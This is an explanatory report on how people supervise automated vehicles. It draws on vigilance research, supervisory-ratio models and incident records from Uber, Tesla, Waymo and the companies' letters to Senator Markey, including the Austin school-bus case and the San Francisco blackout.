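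Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, sometimes for things that were not there. Uber had tried to avoid this problem by delaying the brakes. Braking at every doubtful signal can injure the safety driver, and waiting for certainty means relying on that driver to protect everyone outside the car. Better detection would reduce both risks, but until then the developer has to choose between them.

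Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin used a different arrangement, starting in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Tesla at first withheld its descriptions of the service's crashes. After it released them, Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* listed all 17 from July 2025 to March 2026, and a monitor was present in each.

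These crashes are weak evidence that the monitors failed. In eight of them, another road user ran into the Tesla, which was standing still in six of those cases. One crash involved a dog that ran into the road, and two happened while a remote employee was driving. In the other six, the automated car hit a chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a parked tow truck and, twice, a curb, once after a puncture. It hit the pole at 1 mph and the truck at 4 mph, slowly enough that a person with a brake pedal could have stopped in time if they had seen the danger.

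It is not clear whether Tesla's Robotaxi monitors could take over the driving. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* says that Tesla moved the supervisor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, but Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places a monitor behind the wheel in both remote-driving crashes. Whatever their job title, someone without a wheel or pedals can watch and call for help but cannot take over, and so is not a safety driver in the usual sense.

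Crash rates do not show whether the monitors helped. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, calculated one crash per 57,000 miles from the first 14 reports, compared with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for an average driver. Gioino wrote before Tesla released the crash descriptions, so the count includes crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary Tesla. More importantly, the reports leave out every crash that a monitor prevented. Tesla has since launched its Cybercab service, whose vehicles had eight crashes in two months. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, describes the service as fully autonomous. Measuring the effect of monitors would require comparing crashes with and without them over similar roads and distances.

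### Testing the remedies

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, a new camera system and shorter stretches at the wheel. The NTSB judged that the second person and the camera began to address the oversight failures. It did not measure how well they worked, so the evidence for each change comes from the details of the crash and from laboratory research.

The new camera sounds a chime when the safety driver looks away for several seconds, and it sends a report to a supervisor. If the chime were set to sound after three seconds, it would have sounded in Tempe about three seconds before impact. At the speed it was traveling, the car needed roughly 70 feet to stop under full braking, so the driver would have had a little under two seconds to look up, understand the scene and start braking, which might have been just enough.

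The camera would have been much more useful earlier in the trip. In the three minutes before the crash, seven of the safety driver's glances lasted at least three seconds, and each could have triggered a chime and a report. A supervisor who acted on the first reports could have ended the drive. This is good evidence that cameras can help enforce the rules, provided someone reads the reports. They are less useful against mind wandering, which *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* lists among the factors that affect performance on long watches. A person can look at the road while thinking about something else, and a camera that tracks gaze will record this as attention.

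A second person in the vehicle probably helps mainly as a witness, since few people would stream a television show with a colleague sitting beside them. If each person missed one hazard in ten and their lapses were unrelated, both would miss the same hazard only once in a hundred. The actual rate is likely to be higher, because two people on the same dull road at the same hour tend to lose attention together, and each may rely on the other. The passenger also has to warn the driver, which uses up part of the two to four seconds available in a case like Tempe.

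Shorter spells have the best experimental support, but Uber's limits were far longer than the experiments suggest. Before the crash, its staff could drive for ten hours a day and go four and a half hours without a break. Afterwards, it allowed four hours a shift in the driver's seat, with a compulsory break after two. That is sensible for limiting fatigue, but two hours is still several times longer than the vigilance decrement usually takes to appear. Interrupting the watch every five minutes, as in the clock experiment, would mean pulling over or handing control to a second qualified driver. A break would not have solved the problem in Tempe, where the safety driver had been on duty for only about 45 minutes and was watching a show.

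Alerts work well when they come early enough. About 19 minutes before the crash, the same car warned the same safety driver that the automated system was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later, even though she often failed to watch the road during that trip. The alarm before the crash left her 0.2 seconds to react. In Volvo's simulation, the factory warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. That is less than the three seconds she had needed earlier, although people may react faster in an obvious emergency. In the simulations where Volvo's system avoided the crash, the car braked without any action by the driver.

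Alerts also work only when the system detects that something is wrong. For most of the approach in Tempe, the software predicted no collision, so there was no basis for an alarm. Alerts therefore can't help with the failures that safety drivers are mainly there to catch, which are the ones the system can't detect.

### Achievable or only extendable

In laboratory studies, breaks and feedback sometimes eliminated the decline in performance. But this only restores people to their performance at the start of the watch, when they already miss some targets. It also doesn't address the rarity of failures. Airports can offset this by showing screeners fake threats, but nobody can safely put a pedestrian in front of a test car on a public road. A company could stage such tests in a simulator or on a closed track, but people there know they are being tested.

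People therefore seem able to monitor well for short periods, and for longer with cameras, colleagues and breaks. None of the evidence here shows that one person can keep it up for a whole shift, and a company that relies on someone doing so has designed the job badly. Training and discipline still matter, because streaming a show at the wheel is a serious breach of duty. However, Uber already had a three-week training course and banned phones, and Mackworth had found decades earlier that urging people to pay attention did not help.

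The more dependable changes made the safety driver's attention less critical. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, stopped delaying its own brakes and cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. At 44 mph, a driver who first saw the pedestrian from 243 feet away, where the road straightened, would have had less than three seconds before needing to brake fully, compared with about six at 25 mph. But testing a car only at 25 mph shows little about how it behaves at 45, so a developer who wants to test at higher speeds has to show that the car's other protections will work when the safety driver is not paying attention.

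## Remote assistants for driverless vehicles

Remote assistants respond when a car's software requests help, instead of watching the car for hours. This removes much of the monotony that makes a safety driver's job so difficult, but it works only if the software detects when it needs help. The assistant also has to understand within seconds what is happening on a street they had not been watching.

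In February 2026 Senator Markey asked seven American companies how they organise remote assistance. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox also sent letters.

### One request, step by step

Waymo gave Markey the most detailed description of how a request works. If a delivery van blocks the lane, for example, and the car's software cannot tell whether the van is about to move, the software sends a question and stays in control of the car in the meantime. It may send a question even when it could confidently proceed, because Waymo treats the agent's view as an extra check. A separate system assigns the question to an available agent certified for that type of request.

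According to Waymo's letter, the software resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent replies. For the rest, the agent looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path. The average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", including network delay. The software compares the advice with what its sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. The agent returns to a pool to wait for a request from any car in the fleet.

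Waymo points to a video in which an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed merging again, and the car merged. Many requests are simpler, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car or whether the seats are clean.

Motional's cars send a proposed plan with the question. The car first stops, and the agent either approves the plan or suggests another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area. If that does not work, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

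Agents do not help with emergencies that unfold in a second or two. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road from between stopped vehicles. The car was travelling at 17 mph and braked by itself, and the child had minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that after the impact, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car from the traffic lane to the curb.

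### What each company allows

The table combines information from the letters with figures that the companies later gave Markey's office. Delay is the time, in milliseconds (ms), that a message takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the agent.

| Company | What agents may do | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas and Pennsylvania | No figure |
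| May Mobility | Suggest or approve choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | Michigan | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, move the car short distances, and drive it as a last resort | Texas and California | No figure |
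| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | United States | Worst case 333 ms |

Only Tesla told Markey that its staff may drive a car remotely on the road. An operator must first try every other option, including advice, a new route, a system reboot and a short "nudge" forwards or backwards. The operator can then take direct control if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software limits the speed to 10 mph. Elsewhere in its letter, Tesla gave a stricter rule, that remote driving can start only when the car is stationary. It defended remote driving as a way to move a badly placed car without waiting for emergency services or its own field staff.

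The other companies stress that their agents never drive, but an agent who draws a path around an obstacle makes an important driving decision, even though the software steers. At May Mobility, the agent's approval may allow the vehicle to do something outside its pre-approved behaviour. Such guidance differs from remote driving because the software continues to monitor for people and other vehicles and can stop for them.

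Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move out of the lane at 2 mph, with its wheels at fixed angles. Waymo said in February that it had never used the tool outside training. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* points out that both Waymo and Tesla can move a stuck car remotely, though Tesla's system allows much more freedom.

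### How much the delay matters

Markey's office criticised Waymo because messages from the Philippines take two-thirds longer than messages from its American centres. The difference is only a tenth of a second, during which another vehicle at 35 mph travels about five feet. If the agent takes five seconds to understand the scene and reply, the same vehicle travels more than 250 feet. Most of the risk of outdated advice therefore comes from the time the agent needs to think, which moving the agents closer would not shorten.

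Worst-case delays deserve more attention than average ones. May Mobility's worst delay is half a second, several times its usual delay. Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case. Markey's office found no research or federal standard on how much delay would make remote assistance dangerous, so each company sets its own limit.

Delay is more serious in remote driving, because the driver sees the road late and the car then receives the driver's commands late. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car moves about four and a half feet at Tesla's limit of 10 mph, and less than one foot at 2 mph. A low speed limit therefore compensates for a good deal of delay, but nobody outside Tesla can say how large a safety margin its operators have without the company's delay figure.

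### The case that the vehicle stays in charge

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles can drive safely without an agent. If the connection fails or nobody answers, the vehicle should find a safe place to stop, which could mean pulling off the freeway for an Aurora truck. The software should also reject dangerous advice from an agent. Zoox made this claim most strongly, saying that its robotaxi would not act on any guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

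Markey's office draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that a car that pulls over when it loses contact with remote assistants is relying on them. Both sides have a point, because a car might be able to stop safely every time and still need help to complete a trip. Stopping can also cause problems, as it did when Waymo cars stalled in the streets during a blackout in San Francisco.

Waymo also cites an independent audit of its remote assistance in 2025. The auditor, TÜV SÜD, spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that its practices met an industry guideline and counted as assistance, not driving. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo does what it says, but weaker evidence that the agents' answers are right, since agents at a centre with good procedures can still make mistakes. The guideline comes from an industry consortium, and Aurora says it led the effort to define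 remote assistance.

Outsiders can't easily test these assurances because they rarely hear about advice that a car rejected. In the best public test so far, the advice was wrong and the car followed it.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop.

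NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct how a Waymo passed a school bus that was loading students. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before anyone answered, a fourth car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

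The Austin case shows a limit to the claim that a car can refuse unsafe advice. To reject the remote assistant's "No", the software had to detect that the bus was signalling, but it had sent the question because it could not determine this reliably. In Waymo's cyclist example, the sensors could detect someone about to enter the car's path, so the software had grounds to wait whatever the assistant advised. The safeguard is therefore likely to work best against advice that would cause a collision, and worst against a wrong answer about what something means, such as a signal, a sign or a police officer's gesture.

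Waymo told Markey that it designed its software to refuse unsafe path suggestions. That statement does not cover the Austin incident, in which the agent gave a yes-or-no answer to a factual question. The car might well have braked if a child had stepped in front of it. Zoox promised more broadly that its cars will not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. The Austin incident makes that harder to believe, although the car was not Zoox's and Zoox uses different software.

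Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old information. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines does not explain the error. Delay is also an unlikely cause, because the bus already had its signals on when the Waymo stopped, and its stop arms were still out when the car drove past. A picture a second or two old should have shown the same thing.

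The NTSB has not reported what the agent could see or how long they took to answer. The right remedy depends on those details. If the image was poor, Waymo needs better cameras or a way for the agent to answer "I can't tell". If the agent rushed, Waymo may need to reconsider how it judges speed, since it measures agents on both correctness and handling time. Waymo could also have the software wait for a second opinion whenever the car has stopped for something that looks like a school bus. Waiting would have little downside if the car is already stopped.

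The Waymo was one of six vehicles that passed the bus that morning, and the others had human drivers. This makes the violation less unusual, but the NTSB's account covers only one stop and does not show that Waymo's cars are as good as people at stopping for school buses. A fair comparison would need a count of all the drivers who met a stopped bus, including those who waited.

Without the answer, the Waymo might have stayed where it was until the bus left, or it might still have passed the bus. Other Waymo cars had passed school buses after first slowing or stopping, and the company had already issued a recall for that fault.

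### What federal investigators have found since

The NTSB has published only preliminary facts about Austin and has not determined a probable cause. The other federal investigation concerns the software. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, began examining how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. Waymo said it had finished updating the affected cars by mid-November, and it filed the recall in December.

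In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether that update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after the update. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

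Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, though a citation requires someone to notice a violation and act on it. The new inquiry will examine what caused the later incidents, and has not found that the update failed. It could also clarify how often an agent's answer was involved. If agents were often involved, remote assistance itself needs fixing, whereas if they rarely were, the Austin case was mainly an unusual human error on top of a software problem.

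Waymo has since had trouble with other hard-to-interpret scenes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo counted 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. It suspended freeway trips.

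Road closures are a typical reason for a driverless vehicle to send a request for remote help. Aurora gives an unusual closure as its example of a situation that calls for human judgement. However, a vehicle that wrongly identifies a closed lane as open will not send a request, so better remote assistants cannot correct that kind of error.

### Crashes while Tesla staff were driving

Tesla has reported five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. The Electrek article on the Houston crash describes the first three, and *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes the two from August.

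| Date | City | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | 8 mph | The car would not go forward. The operator accelerated, turned left over a curb and hit a metal fence. |
| January 2026 | Austin | 9 mph | The operator took over to help with navigation and hit a temporary construction barricade. |
| May 2026 | Houston | 2 mph | The operator was moving the car out of a dead-end road and hit a tree stump hidden on a grassy slope. |
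| August 2026 | Dallas | 0.4 mph | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV. The operator moved it forward and touched the SUV. |
| August 2026 | Austin | About 1 mph | The operator was driving through an alley, between a utility pole and a dumpster, and hit the dumpster. |

The last three crashes caused only property damage. All five happened within Tesla's 10 mph limit, so the limit made the crashes less severe but did not prevent them. It also allows impacts much harder than a scrape. A car moving at 9 mph has about 20 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 2 mph, the speed Waymo's recovery tool would use.

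In the slowest crashes, delay probably mattered less than the difficulty of judging a narrow gap through cameras. At 0.4 mph, a car moves about two inches in 300 ms. That can still be enough to hit a parked SUV, but a person standing in the street could have seen the gap directly and told the operator to stop. In the first two crashes, the safety monitor inside the car asked for help, and the operator who then took control had a worse view of the surroundings than the monitor did.

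These crashes also show that companies' voluntary disclosures are limited. Markey had asked for a description of every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Two of the five crashes had already happened when Tesla replied in late March 2026, but Tesla did not answer that question. The public learned of them when Tesla released its crash descriptions in May. Waymo replied five weeks after the Austin school bus incident and treated its answer as confidential. Motional said it had no such crashes or near misses.

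The reports are still imperfect. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blog post by an analyst critical of Tesla, points out that two of the five reports mention a remote operator only in the written description, not in the field for the driver. A search of that field alone would find only three of the five crashes.

Motorhead also found no mention of remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. Both companies say they do not drive their cars remotely, so this is expected and does not show that their staff would drive better. They leave a stuck car to its own software or to someone who goes to collect it, which avoids the risk of remote-driving crashes but may block the road for longer.

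### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

Tesla's crash reports include only the remote takeovers that ended in a crash, so Lambert's observation that every takeover in them ended in a collision does not show how often takeovers lead to crashes.

According to Motorhead, Tesla's cars drove nearly 2 million miles without a safety monitor between 22 January and the end of September 2026. Three of the five remote-driving crashes happened in that period, or roughly one for every 650,000 miles. This rate is a poor measure of the operators' safety because Tesla's software drove most of those miles. Tesla has not published how many times the operators took control. Three crashes would mean a crash rate of 10% if they did so 30 times, but 0.1% if they did so 3,000 times.

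It would also be unfair to compare the operators with ordinary drivers. Operators mostly take over when the car is already stuck, often in a tight space, so they handle a much higher share of difficult manoeuvres. The number of cars has also been changing quickly. Electrek cited about 26 active Tesla robotaxis in three Texas cities in June, while NHTSA (2026) estimated the total at 1,000 in October. The second figure counts all existing vehicles, including some that may seldom carry passengers, but a crash total from one part of the year still cannot be applied to another.

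The public record contains one well-documented wrong answer from a Waymo agent. That error should be compared with the number of agents' answers that the cars followed, not with the more than 400,000 paid trips and 4 million miles the cars were completing each week in February. The count of errors is also incomplete. The bus in Austin had cameras that recorded passing vehicles, but a wrong answer on a street without cameras might leave no trace outside the company.

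Waymo's staffing limits how much help people can give its cars. With 70 agents on duty at all times, Waymo has 11,760 hours of their work a week. At an assumed average of 20 mph, the cars' 4 million weekly miles take 200,000 hours. Even if the agents never paused and each handled one car at a time, they could attend to only about 6% of the driving, and the real figure could be anywhere below that. This supports Waymo's claim that people are not secretly driving its cars. But 6% would be nearly two minutes per trip, enough time for several requests.

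All seven companies refused to say how often agents intervene. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a trade secret and also a poor measure of its software, which sends many requests that it then resolves itself. The second argument is reasonable, but Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's driving plan, and that figure would exclude requests the software resolved alone. May Mobility said that publishing the numbers could mislead people because companies count these events differently, a problem that a common definition would address.

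Motional came closest to giving a figure. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. The drop suggests the software has become better at getting around such obstacles, but it does not show whether total interactions rose or fell.

The companies almost certainly have better data than they have released. Waymo logs every interaction and scores its agents for correctness, and Tesla audits a random selection of help requests to check whether the operator acted correctly. Each company could use these records to estimate how often its staff make mistakes. For the estimate to be useful to outsiders, Waymo would have to publish how many answers its cars followed and what share of them reviewers found wrong. Tesla would also need to publish how many times its operators took control and how far they drove.

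## How many machines or cases one person can supervise

In February 2026 Waymo had one remote assistance agent on duty for roughly every 43 vehicles. The number of machines per supervisor on duty is called the supervisory ratio. A higher ratio saves money until machines wait too long for help or the supervisor stops checking each one properly. The same trade-off applies to people who review insurance claims or moderate posts, for whom the ratio is the number of cases per person per hour.

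### The standard estimate

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can operate at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive it from how long a robot can work unaided before its performance becomes unacceptable and how long a person then takes to deal with the robot.

Suppose a machine runs for 10 minutes unaided and then needs 30 seconds of a supervisor's time. A full cycle lasts 630 seconds, and the machine needs the supervisor for 30 of them, or one part in 21. A supervisor who did nothing else could therefore look after 21 such machines. In general:

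machines per person = (time unaided ÷ time per interaction) + 1

The division gives the number of machines that can run while the supervisor deals with another one, and the "plus one" is that other machine.

This estimate is a ceiling because it assumes that each machine needs help at the exact moment the supervisor becomes free. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) also includes the time a machine waits when the supervisor is busy with another one or has not yet noticed the problem. If each interaction also involves 30 seconds of waiting, the answer falls from 21 to 11 (600 ÷ 60 + 1). In the study, delays in noticing and understanding new situations cut estimated capacity by 36%, even though the system was highly automated and should have produced little queueing.

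Supervisors can also misjudge how long a machine can manage alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that separates a robot's actual self-sufficiency from a person's estimate of it. It found that the two most common formulas overestimated how many robots people could handle. For example, a supervisor who checks a machine every five minutes when it could run for ten can look after 11 machines instead of 21.

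The formula is also easy to misuse. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens the time it can run unaided without making it more useful. Adding machines also makes each interaction longer, because the supervisor has more to remember. An employer who times interactions with three machines and uses the result to plan for 21 will therefore overestimate how many machines one person can supervise.

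### The Coventry experiment

The formula works best for machines that signal when they need help. If the supervisor has to spot the problem, the limit is probably much lower. Earlier estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person could supervise ranged from two to 12, partly because most studies had combined watching with helping. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University separated the two tasks. Their 24 participants watched between three and nine simulated automated vehicles and had to identify those that needed help and assign them to a separate remote operator.

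Participants monitored best with five to seven vehicles and understood the situation best with five. With only three, they tended to micromanage, misreading ordinary situations and handing over vehicles that did not need help, which can create unnecessary work for someone else.

The results for nine vehicles are less clear. The paper's abstract says people could manage temporary surges of up to nine without a significant loss of performance. Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) says performance "dropped considerably" at nine. Both could be true, because a real decline may not be statistically significant in a study of 24 people. Employers should not treat nine as a safe number on this evidence.

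Bogg and Birrell (2026) describe the method in more detail in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*. Each participant completed four 15-minute trials, with three, five, seven and nine vehicles, all shown as video recordings on one 50-inch screen. About every ten minutes, each vehicle met a situation designed to tempt the participant to step in. Participants helped 92% of the time when a vehicle asked for help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. They relied heavily on the vehicles' own messages, so the experiment provides less evidence about vehicles that are in trouble without detecting it.

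Participants were also more likely to step in the longer a vehicle stood still. More than half of the needless interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, and some participants said updates on the passengers would have helped. Better information might therefore let one person watch more vehicles.

Each trial was too short to show the full vigilance decrement or the effects of a working day. The participants were experienced drivers acting as operators, with little monitoring experience. Trained staff might manage more vehicles, though perhaps not for a whole shift. Five to seven vehicles is a reasonable estimate of how many a novice can watch for 15 minutes.

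Participants took 13 seconds on average to respond. If each vehicle needs attention once every ten minutes, the formula gives 47 vehicles per person, far more than anyone in the experiment could watch well. Much of the difference comes from the time people spend checking vehicles that turn out to be fine, which the formula leaves out. Waymo's agents answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously, so its ratio of 43 vehicles per agent does not show that the company is understaffed.

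### Why average load misleads

A supervisor can have enough time on average and still keep machines waiting. Suppose the machines in the earlier example need help at random moments and each request takes a random amount of time. With 11 machines, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about 23 seconds, and the supervisor is busy 51% of the time. With 21 machines, the average wait is about 95 seconds, and the supervisor is busy 87% of the time. The supervisor's remaining 13% may not be room for more machines, because each machine already waits about four times as long as it would with 11.

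Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, gave 23 people two minutes to resolve simultaneous requests for help from between one and four simulated vehicles at road works. Participants could handle several requests at once, but their performance suffered, and pilot tests had already shown that four were highly demanding. Participants preferred to choose from paths that the system offered, and they resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw the path themselves. A company may therefore be able to assign more vehicles to each person by making the requests simpler to answer.

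The queueing model assumes that machines need help independently of one another. This is reasonable if a badly parked van blocks one car and a fallen branch blocks another, but not if the same event affects hundreds of cars.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote assistance agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

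The timeline below combines a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, with San Francisco's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Waymo's cars met dark signals and crossed them without notable problems. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reached the substation. A Waymo was blocking traffic, and they had to move it. |
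| About 3 p.m. | Waymo began returning cars to its depot because its own facilities had lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rose well above normal, and agents took longer to answer. |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers sent out an ambulance. A stopped Waymo blocked its way, and it arrived 40 minutes late. |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers called Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew. Ten minutes later, one was still on hold. |
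| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up efforts to park or recall its cars. |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports to the city about driverless cars reached their peak. |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of just under two per vehicle. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistook the number of stops for the number of vehicles when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve a Waymo vehicle at least 63 times.

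Waymo points out that the total includes stops for congestion and other ordinary reasons, so slow answers from agents did not cause all of them. The city's count is probably too low, because staff put emergency work ahead of record-keeping. The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

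Waymo's hotline for emergency services was overloaded too, and did not have enough staff for an emergency. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road.

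Waymo attributes the delays to the surge in requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and said after the blackout that it was adapting them to its current scale. Poor connections may also have contributed, and more agents could not have answered cars that had lost their connection. LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* quotes a company spokesperson who blamed some of the delays on the outage's effect on "local connectivity". In its later filing, Waymo mentioned only the volume of requests.

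Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote agents handle each car separately. An agent could resolve one car's request correctly and still leave it stuck behind another car whose request was pending.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had problems. Nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, which supports his criticism. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said it had waited so that passengers could finish their trips. Suspending service earlier would probably have helped, but it would not have cleared the streets immediately, because cars would still have had to get through the dark junctions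 to reach a depot.

Waymo would not say at a January conference how many of its robotaxis had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it still declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles or to say how long stopped cars had blocked traffic.

### More agents or fewer questions

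A surge in requests can quickly overwhelm a team with plenty of spare time. For example, Waymo had roughly 70 agents on duty and 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. The rest of this example is invented. Suppose each request takes an agent 20 seconds and each vehicle normally sends two an hour. During a blackout, 800 vehicles start sending one every two minutes.

| Per hour | Normal conditions | Blackout |
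|---|---|---|
| Requests from the 800 affected vehicles | 1,600 | 24,000 |
| Requests from the other 2,200 vehicles | 4,400 | 4,400 |
| Total requests | 6,000 | 28,400 |
| Requests that 70 agents can clear | 12,600 | 12,600 |
| Growth of the backlog | None | 15,800 |

Under normal conditions, the agents are busy less than half the time. During the blackout, about a quarter of the fleet creates nearly twice as much work as the whole team can handle.

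A real backlog would not keep growing at this rate, because a car waiting for an answer would not send another question until it got one. If each affected car drove for two minutes after every answer before asking again, it would stand still for about three and a half minutes per question. The overload would show up mainly as stopped cars, and each stop would be long enough to be included in the count Waymo gave the commission.

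Waymo would need 158 agents to keep up with 28,400 requests an hour, 88 more than it has on duty. Cutting the affected cars' questions by about two-thirds would have the same effect and be much faster, because new agents need training and certification before they can handle live requests.

Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote staff. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, and a sudden increase in requests about dark traffic lights triggers an internal alert. A Waymo director said that cars in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

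This change also removes a human check that Waymo had added as a precaution. How much safety is lost depends on how often agents told a car not to proceed, which Waymo has not published. If they almost always agreed with the software, the check caused long delays for little added safety. Marking blackout areas also does not prepare the fleet for other problems that affect many cars at once, such as an earthquake that damages roads across the city.

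Zoox has a more general safeguard. It told Senator Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its agents are and can make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more agents or transfer work to another centre. Making fewer cars available limits new demand on agents whatever the cause, but it does not help the cars already on the road. At the March hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood called on Waymo to expand its staff and prepare to bring in many more people during emergencies. Removing questions and keeping reserve staff work best together, because the first helps with problems the company has foreseen and the second can help with the others.

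### Shifts and breaks

The number of people on duty also depends on how long they can work and how often they rest. Four of the seven companies that Markey questioned described their shifts.

| Company | Working hours | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week | Lunch and other breaks away from the workstation; no lengths given |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, including all breaks | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
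| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours in the seat, for at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
| Waymo | Typically nine hours, in staggered shifts | Agents can log out when tired; no schedule given |

Motional and Nuro did not state their staff's working hours, and Zoox said only that its staff take regular breaks. None of the letters gave the number of vehicles each person supervises, although Senator Markey had asked for policies on that ratio. Waymo's ratio can be estimated only because it disclosed its fleet size and the number of agents on duty.

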